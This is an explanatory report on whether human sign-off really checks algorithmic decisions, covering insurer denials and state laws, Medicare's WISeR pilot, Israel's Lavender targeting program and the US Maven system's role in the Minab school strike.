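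### Why patients do not appeal

Most patients who need post-acute care are old and have just been seriously ill. Nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline last year were about denials. Callers often don't know how to begin an appeal, some can't wait for the result, and others face one denial after another.

Patients also have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons. When coverage in a nursing facility is about to end, the patient gets a standard notice. According to UnitedHealth's filing, she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. A patient whose insurer misread her physiotherapist's notes may therefore not appeal, because she may not know about the mistake.

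Hospitals can help patients appeal when an insurer refuses to cover a nursing-facility admission, and they have a reason to, because they need to free the bed. This may be why patients appeal these denials more often than Medicare Advantage denials in general. A patient who is already in a nursing facility may have only her family to help her appeal.

Patients who appealed after being refused admission to a nursing facility waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. They often spend that time in hospital, where extra days increase the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). An elderly patient who needs rehabilitation to walk again may also lose strength while waiting.

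A patient already in a nursing facility who stays while she appeals may have to pay for the extra days herself if she loses. At an illustrative price of $400 a day, three weeks would cost $8,400. A patient without savings may go home the day her coverage ends, even if she would probably have won her appeal.

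## Laws that require a clinician to decide a denial

Several American states have responded to disputes like those over UnitedHealth and Cigna by letting insurers use software to approve care but requiring a qualified human to decide any denial. These laws are stricter about denials because a wrong one can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

### What the state laws require

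California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software, so an insurer can't avoid it by using a program that follows fixed rules. State regulators may inspect the software and fine a health plan that breaks the law, and a plan's wilful violation is a crime.

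Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point. It forbids insurers to use an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer could argue that a doctor who glanced at the algorithm's recommendation and agreed with it had supplied a second basis. Nebraska also requires insurers to disclose that they use AI.

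Georgia's SB 444 takes effect in January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), it expressly lets AI take part in decisions, but a qualified human must review the case with a clinical peer before the AI can issue a denial, and the AI cannot override the peer's judgment. Insurers don't have to tell patients or doctors that they use AI. This makes the law harder to enforce, because patients who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to complain to the regulator.

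### Plans that state law cannot reach

These laws leave out many insured people. A federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, prevents states from regulating health plans in which the employer pays the claims itself. Most workers with insurance through an employer are in such plans. They often don't know it, because a company like Cigna may run the plan and put its name on the insurance card. States also have almost no power over Medicare Advantage plans because federal Medicare law overrides state law, which is also why a judge dismissed most of the claims in *Lokken*.

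Since January 2024, a separate federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* also cites a 2024 federal rule for the principle that AI should not be the sole basis for denying care. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance applying the Medicare Advantage rule to predicted lengths of stay. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it must reassess the patient before ending coverage, so it can't stop payment on day 17 solely because nH Predict predicted a 17-day stay.

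Federal action could also threaten the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Even a federal AI statute might not override these laws, because under a 1945 law an act of Congress overrides state insurance regulation only if it specifically concerns insurance. Congress could write the AI statute to meet that condition.

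### How an insurer could comply without a real review

None of the four state laws sets a minimum time for a review, and none makes insurers publish how often their clinicians reject the software's recommendation. California already allowed only clinicians to issue these denials before SB 1120. If the allegations against Cigna are right, a doctor can approve a denial in 1.2 seconds. SB 1120 should rule that out, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to check.

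A minimum review time would also make denials more expensive. At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents and ten minutes costs $25. An insurer that had to spend $25 on each denial would lose money by refusing a $20 test. But some denials are obvious and don't need ten minutes, and a doctor could leave a file open without reading it.

Software can also affect denials before a clinician sees the file. Stacie Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who gain when insurers deny less. She accepts the insurers' statement that AI does not deny claims, but points out in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that it determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

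Suppose 1,000 patients request a treatment and 900 of them qualify for it. The software approves 800 of the valid requests and sends the other 200 requests to a doctor. Half of those 200 are also valid, but the software may have held them back because the treating doctors described symptoms in words it did not recognise. If the reviewing doctor assumes that requests the software held back are probably invalid and denies them all, she will deny 100 patients who qualify. This meets the legal requirement that a human decide every denial, but only the patients whose requests the software held back risked being denied.

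The reviewer may also rely on the software's summary of the case. If that summary leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, even a careful reviewer may deny an operation that the full record supports. California's requirement to consider the patient's history helps only if the reviewer opens the full record.

Insurers have a good answer to part of this criticism. UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say that AI does not deny care. Fast approvals also help patients. Sutter's own company is working with a national insurer to authorize radiology automatically, and says that answers come back within an hour, with a 92% success rate. A law that also required clinicians to review approvals would delay thousands of undisputed scans.

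Insurers can also argue that they remain legally responsible for every denial, whatever software they use. That gives them only a weak reason to be careful when few patients appeal and courts take years to decide. A regulator could check whether the routing is fair by sending a random sample of all requests to doctors who don't know which ones the software approved.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has adopted the same rule in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. One private technology company handles each state. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior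 authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

The pilot, which excludes emergency care, started with about 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that these services have been a source of fraud and waste, and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. A correct denial can therefore protect a patient as well as save money.

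Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the company uses software and clinicians to compare them with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS wants the software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Before the company refuses a request, a suitably licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. The guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

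The company can also dismiss a request without considering medical need, for example because the patient's Medicare number is wrong. The doctor then has to submit a new request.

Doctors may skip prior authorization and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the doctor risks not being paid. A company must exempt doctors from both kinds of review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved.

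### Paying the reviewer for denials

CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. An approval earns them nothing. The payment for each refusal is:

Payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is there so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier q is 1 for companies that score at least 85% on measures such as accuracy and speed, 0.95 for scores from 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for lower scores.

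If Medicare spends an average of $2,000 on a procedure and the discount is 5%, a denial earns $475 for a company with a good quality score. A company with the worst score earns $427.50 and could make up the difference by denying about 11% more requests. The multiplier is therefore a small penalty for inaccuracy.

Other rules do more to discourage wrong denials. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company gets only one payment per patient for a service and pays for reviewing repeated requests itself. It loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. CMS can also audit the companies, withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot.

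These rules work best when somebody contests the denial. In the example above, if doctors overturn half of a company's wrong refusals, the company still earns $237.50 on average from each wrong refusal, minus the cost of the extra reviews. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the full $475. Medicare's ordinary contractors don't have this incentive because CMS pays them what their reviews cost, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

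CMS could remove the companies' financial reason to prefer a denial by paying them a fixed fee for each review and a bonus for accuracy. It would then have to pay them even if they saved Medicare nothing.

### Contesting a refusal

A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the patient's condition. The refusal letter has to explain the decision in detail, and the patient gets a copy. The letter is better than the standard notice that ends coverage in a nursing facility, which gives no detailed reasons.

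However, neither the doctor nor the patient can formally appeal the refusal itself. They can appeal only after the doctor has performed the procedure and submitted a claim, and Medicare has denied it. Before treatment, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the cost of a nerve stimulator therefore has no appeal in practice, and depends on her doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

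### Results from the first months

Most of the available figures on denials come from CMS records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that about 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care.

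These high rates don't show that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing, and a company can refuse a request because paperwork is missing. The figures EFF highlighted also don't show how many refusals doctors later overturned. They do show that a company can refuse most requests even when a clinician signs every refusal.

There is stronger evidence of delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In April, the University of Washington's hospitals reported waiting 15 to 20 days for an answer, up from three days for standard requests and one for urgent ones before the pilot, according to Senator Cantwell's office. A delayed request can leave a patient in pain for weeks without a clinician having to sign a denial. A rule that covers only denials does not address this, but SB 1120 also forbids software to delay care.

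Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the companies between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It said that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters and that Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones. Without a letter, a doctor doesn't know what to correct. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said neither had affected its clinical reviews.

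The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and said it would approve every request until it was. That is a sensible default for an unfinished system, because it puts the burden of the delay on Medicare instead of patients. Ohio doctors still complained in March of long waits that left patients in pain.

Patients received less of the targeted care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the rest of the country, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services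 that didn't need authorization, so the pilot probably caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, since the study ended in June and many requests were still waiting in the spring.

GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. CMS still plans to add services.

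### Whether such laws change outcomes

To tell whether one of these state laws worked, researchers would need to know whether the share of wrong denials had fallen. Independent doctors could check this by reviewing random samples of denials from before and after the law, as they could for nH Predict. A fall in the number of denials would not be enough, because insurers might be approving more requests that don't qualify.

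To measure the effect of California's SB 1120, researchers would also need a comparison group. The same insurer often runs California plans that the law covers and employer-funded plans that state law doesn't reach. If wrong denials fell more in the covered plans after January 2025, the law probably helped. If the insurer used the same reviewers for both and changed its practice everywhere, the comparison would understate the effect. Records of review times and of how often clinicians overruled the software would help explain the result.

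There seems to be no published study of this kind. California is the best place for one, since Nebraska's and Arizona's laws took effect only in 2026 and Georgia's has not yet taken effect. WISeR can't be used to isolate the effect of clinician review, because CMS introduced it in the same six states at the same time as prior authorization, new software and payment for denials.

In June 2024, five months after the rule on individual circumstances took effect, Medicare Advantage insurers were still reversing nearly all the nursing-facility refusals that patients appealed. Without comparable figures from before the rule, this doesn't show that the rule had no effect, but the rule was clearly not enough to make first decisions reliable.

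## Israel's Lavender system and the approval of human targets

The state insurance laws let software help with a case as long as a clinician decides each denial. The Israeli military says it follows a similar rule in Gaza, with software helping analysts and people deciding whom to attack. But in April 2024, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, cited six unnamed intelligence officers who described much less human review. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers spent about 20 seconds checking each man picked out by a program called Lavender before approving him for bombing. The military denies much of this account.

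### The process the officers described

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to confirm from several sources that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find his address and establish that he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to target every member of the military wing, including junior fighters it had never routinely tracked.

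The Israeli military used Lavender to identify suspected militants. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that such a program could treat as suspicious, including changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

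Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. In an interview, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the developers start with a few confirmed militants, and the program measures how closely everyone else resembles them (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*). As with face recognition, a score of 80 therefore does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the person is a militant.

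Officers set a threshold and treated people who scored above it as potential targets. At its longest, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, the only identity check left was to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, often listening to a voice, and had "zero added value as a human".

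Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked the men and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The air force used unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole house, against junior suspects because the army wanted to save its more expensive bombs. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

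### How the threshold changes the list

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold for attacking. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The table shows why, using invented figures. It assumes that there are 30,000 militants and that people with lower scores are less likely to be among them.

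| Lowest score on the list | People listed | Wrongly listed | Share wrong | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 20,500 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 12.5% | 12,500 |
| 70 | 40,000 | 12,500 | 31% | 2,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long but produces 25 times as many errors. The longer list also includes most of the militants missing from the shorter one, so a commander who wants more targets has a reason to lower the threshold.

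The 90% accuracy figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold, the share of errors probably rose. The figure also depends on what staff counted as a correct result. According to Abraham, they checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data. If staff used an equally loose definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

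### What a 20-second check can catch

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working ten-hour shifts could finish in just over two days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. These figures are illustrative, because the list kept changing and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

A check of the target's sex would miss most of these errors. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An officer who listened to the phone would hear a man's voice and approve the strike. Lavender also marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. In the earlier formula for uncorrected errors, the share of errors the reviewer caught was therefore close to zero for men, and the share of people who could appeal was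 zero.

Testing a random sample was a sensible way to audit the program, but the army used the result to justify removing individual checks. When each error may kill a family, an error rate of one in ten is a strong reason to keep those checks.

One officer defended this practice by saying that there is no time in war to investigate every junior suspect. Another, B., said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving officers may have chosen targets badly on their own, and nobody has published an error rate for the older method. But the army could have used the program to find suspects and calmer officers to check them. Spending an hour checking each of the 37,000 suspects would have taken 100 officers 37 ten-hour days.

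### Deaths that a perfect list would not prevent

Lavender's mistakes explain only some of the civilian deaths that the officers described. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. For strikes on some senior commanders, it allowed more than 100. People set these limits and also chose to attack junior fighters at home and to use unguided bombs. B. said attacks became much harder when the army temporarily reduced the limit to five, because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family inside.

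One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the air force bombed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and ten of the targets were not militants, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten men marked by mistake. A list without errors would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 of these civilians, but the other 900 would still die in strikes on men Lavender had identified correctly.

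### The military's account

In a statement published in full by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of people who may be attacked. It says analysts must independently verify that every target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own stricter rules, and commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians.

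The statement also denies that the military uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023. Abraham reports that the speaker described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The speaker also stressed that people made the final decisions.

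In October 2026 a military source described the approval process in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. Analysts compile the intelligence, and another intelligence officer decides whether to put the target forward. Separate staff plan the strike, and legal advisers review both the plan and the intelligence. A commander then approves it, rejects it or sends it back, and can reconsider if new information arrives.

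If the army took all these steps for every junior suspect, the 20-second check was only an early one. But people at a later step would catch a mistaken identity only if they looked at the evidence again. A planner can choose a suitable bomb and correctly estimate the number of civilians, but do so for the wrong man's house. The lawyers could catch the mistake in their review, depending on what they read and how long they had.

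### Whether both accounts could be true

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. His explanation is plausible, since reviewers in Poland's employment service and Australia's Robodebt scheme also had formal powers they rarely used.

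Elliott's supporting calculation is less convincing. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he doubts that about ten lawyers on duty could have reviewed them carefully. By his figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The figures also date from before the army let officers adopt Lavender's list automatically.

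Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because commanders can learn to apply the law themselves. He also warned against treating claims from unnamed sources as established fact. Both points are fair, but a commander who knows the law still needs someone to confirm that the man in the house is a militant.

### The 2026 film and what remains unverified

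In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most from intelligence. Interviewees said the army could approve up to 20 expected civilian deaths for a strike on a junior fighter and 200 for one on a senior commander, and one said it had approved a strike expected to kill 500.

The Israeli military replied to the film *NAZA* on 1 October. It said it had never approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, and that AI had never independently selected a target (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, 2026). It also said the film had confused permission to kill a fixed number of civilians with thresholds above which a more senior commander had to approve the strike. It described the real thresholds as "much lower" but did not disclose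 them (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims 'fundamental errors'*, 2026).

The two accounts of these numbers are closer than they seem, because a lower-ranking officer can approve a strike below the threshold if it doesn't need senior approval. In 2024 one of Abraham's sources said that officers could bomb a junior suspect and kill 20 civilians "even without special permission". The two sides still disagree about how high the thresholds were and whether anyone weighed each strike below them. Publishing the thresholds would settle how high they were.

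The military also says that the witnesses saw only the early stages of targeting. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had worked on final authorisation, according to *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle that criticises the film. Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* reports that The Guardian also said it had relied on classified documents and more than 100 sources. Documents would be much better evidence than anonymous testimony if outsiders could examine them. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the 24 interviewees discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another, and that only one supports the claim about 500 deaths.

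No court or official inquiry seems to have published findings on Lavender's error rate or the 20-second check. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, including some with unintended civilian deaths (JNS, *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*). No public count exists of how many people on Lavender's list the military attacked, how many of them were militants, or how many others died with them. The military's approval logs could show what evidence officers opened and how often they rejected a name.

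### What the laws of war require

The laws of war impose three main duties on anyone planning an attack. One is distinction, which allows an army to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The Israeli military says that a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. Ordinary police officers and civil defence workers are generally not lawful targets, even if Hamas pays their salaries.

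Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must judge this from what they know beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than expected is not automatically unlawful. The third duty is to take feasible precautions. An army must do what it practically can to verify the target, choose weapons and times that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

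None of these duties sets a minimum time. Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm the final details about a man analysts had already investigated. But in the process the officers described, nobody had investigated the target beforehand, and a voice check can't distinguish a militant from his brother. If their account is accurate, it is very hard to see how the army met its duty to verify targets, especially as it knew about the 10% error rate.

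How much checking is feasible also depends on urgency. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide. A man asleep at home is usually a less immediate threat, and the army could often have waited another day to check who he was, though if he was a fighter, he might have attacked soldiers in the meantime.

A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians would also conflict with proportionality if officers applied it without considering the particular target. The military says officers assessed each strike individually. Such assessments could still be wrong, and a junior fighter's death would rarely bring enough military advantage to justify killing 20 civilians.

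Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* concludes that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they relied on such tools without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. Woodcock and Rehak go further, arguing that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Their argument depends heavily on reports of how the military uses Lavender, which the military disputes.

### Whether to blame the software or the commanders

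Some critics think the attention to AI lets commanders avoid blame. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, said the way the army used these systems came down to "human decisions". People set Lavender's threshold and the number of civilians officers were allowed to kill. People also ordered the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

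Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that commanders could not have carried out their intentions on this scale without AI. He cites a newspaper report that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, up to 10 November, which was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and about three times as many per day.

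These figures don't measure Lavender's effect because they include buildings, which the army used another program, the Gospel, to find. According to the same newspaper account, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government willing to do that could cause enormous destruction without a target list, as air forces did in the Second World War.

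Ben Daniel's argument is stronger for the attacks on junior suspects in their homes. The older method could handle a few dozen people, so the army probably couldn't have identified tens of thousands and followed them home without software. Relying on software doesn't reduce the commanders' responsibility, because they approved automatic use of the list after their own staff had found that about one name in ten was wrong.

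## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. Unlike Lavender, which scored people, it also handles vehicles, equipment and buildings. Planners relied on it heavily in the US attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A US military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and nobody who reviewed the target corrected the mistake.

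### What Maven does

Project Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017, develops computer vision programs that detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System software displays those detections alongside radar, intercepted communications and intelligence files. The software combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

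A planner can prepare a strike on the same screen. The system classifies objects, suggests and ranks targets, and proposes weapons. It also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of what Claude does differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, military lawyers may start from an argument for the attack, which makes it easier to approve a strike without independently reviewing the evidence.

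Intelligence analysts write the target records that go into Maven. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review what comes out, and a commander decides whether to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. By that account, Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

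Maven's main attraction is speed. A former head of the intelligence agency that runs Project Maven said it could handle 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), he also said that a 20-person team using both systems had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a team of 20 did make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

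The published accuracy figures are poor. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times reports that a separate Air Force program in 2021 was right about 25% of the time while giving its confidence as 90%. These figures are old, and the programs have probably improved since.

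These accuracy figures also have little bearing on the Minab strike. They measure how well software recognises an object in an image, which matters most for unknown or moving targets, but the school was a fixed site already on file. Recognising a two-storey building perfectly would not necessarily have shown that children were inside.

### From naval compound to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a base belonging to the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

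In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

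The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, its age can't be the whole explanation, because the walls, entrances and playground were already visible by 2018. Someone looking at a 2019 image could have seen that the site had changed, but only by comparing it with an older one or asking what the markings were.

In late February 2026, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. After diplomatic talks collapsed, the planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. They entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Officials told reporters that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

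Three more checks could have caught the error:

- Target vetting examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the opening strikes of a campaign.
- Reviewers normally look at a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is not known whether anyone asked for this either.
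- Civilian-harm specialists map the area around a target and look for signs of civilians. Their review was not compulsory but had become routine. Nobody from these teams reviewed Minab, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* says there were at least three. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

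Most of the specific death tolls come from Iran. In March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Minab's prosecutor later listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not published a count.

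### What the Pentagon inquiry found

In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The Pentagon has not released the report, so almost everything known about its findings comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

These officials describe smaller mistakes that added up. The intelligence was out of date, planners had too little time, and the civilian-harm teams had lost most of their staff. Some people at Central Command also relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not say why those people expected this. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error.

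Earlier accounts emphasized different causes. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both could be true, since people maintained the record where the error began, and other people failed to check the list that software made from it.

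On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site. It said the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

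The officials said in September that the Pentagon report had been nearly complete for months. According to *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed*, an article in the Hezbollah-aligned outlet Al-Ahed News, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. It had still not appeared in late November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

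### Why nobody caught the mistake

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blame the people who compile target lists and think AI would probably have avoided the error. An internet search would have found the school. Their argument is strong, but software that could compare satellite images already existed. Reviewers normally asked for that comparison only after noticing an anomaly, and here they had noticed none. Better software would have helped only if it had checked every target automatically.

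Another explanation is that the pace of the campaign left no time to check. If a civilian-harm specialist needed ten minutes to look up each site online, the original team of ten could have checked 1,000 sites in less than two ten-hour days, but the one remaining member would have needed almost 17. The pace was therefore a problem partly because so few people were left to check the sites.

But the database entry had been wrong for years before the rush, and at least some of the reviews that missed the error presumably took place in peacetime. A few more days might only have given another person time to read the same wrong entry.

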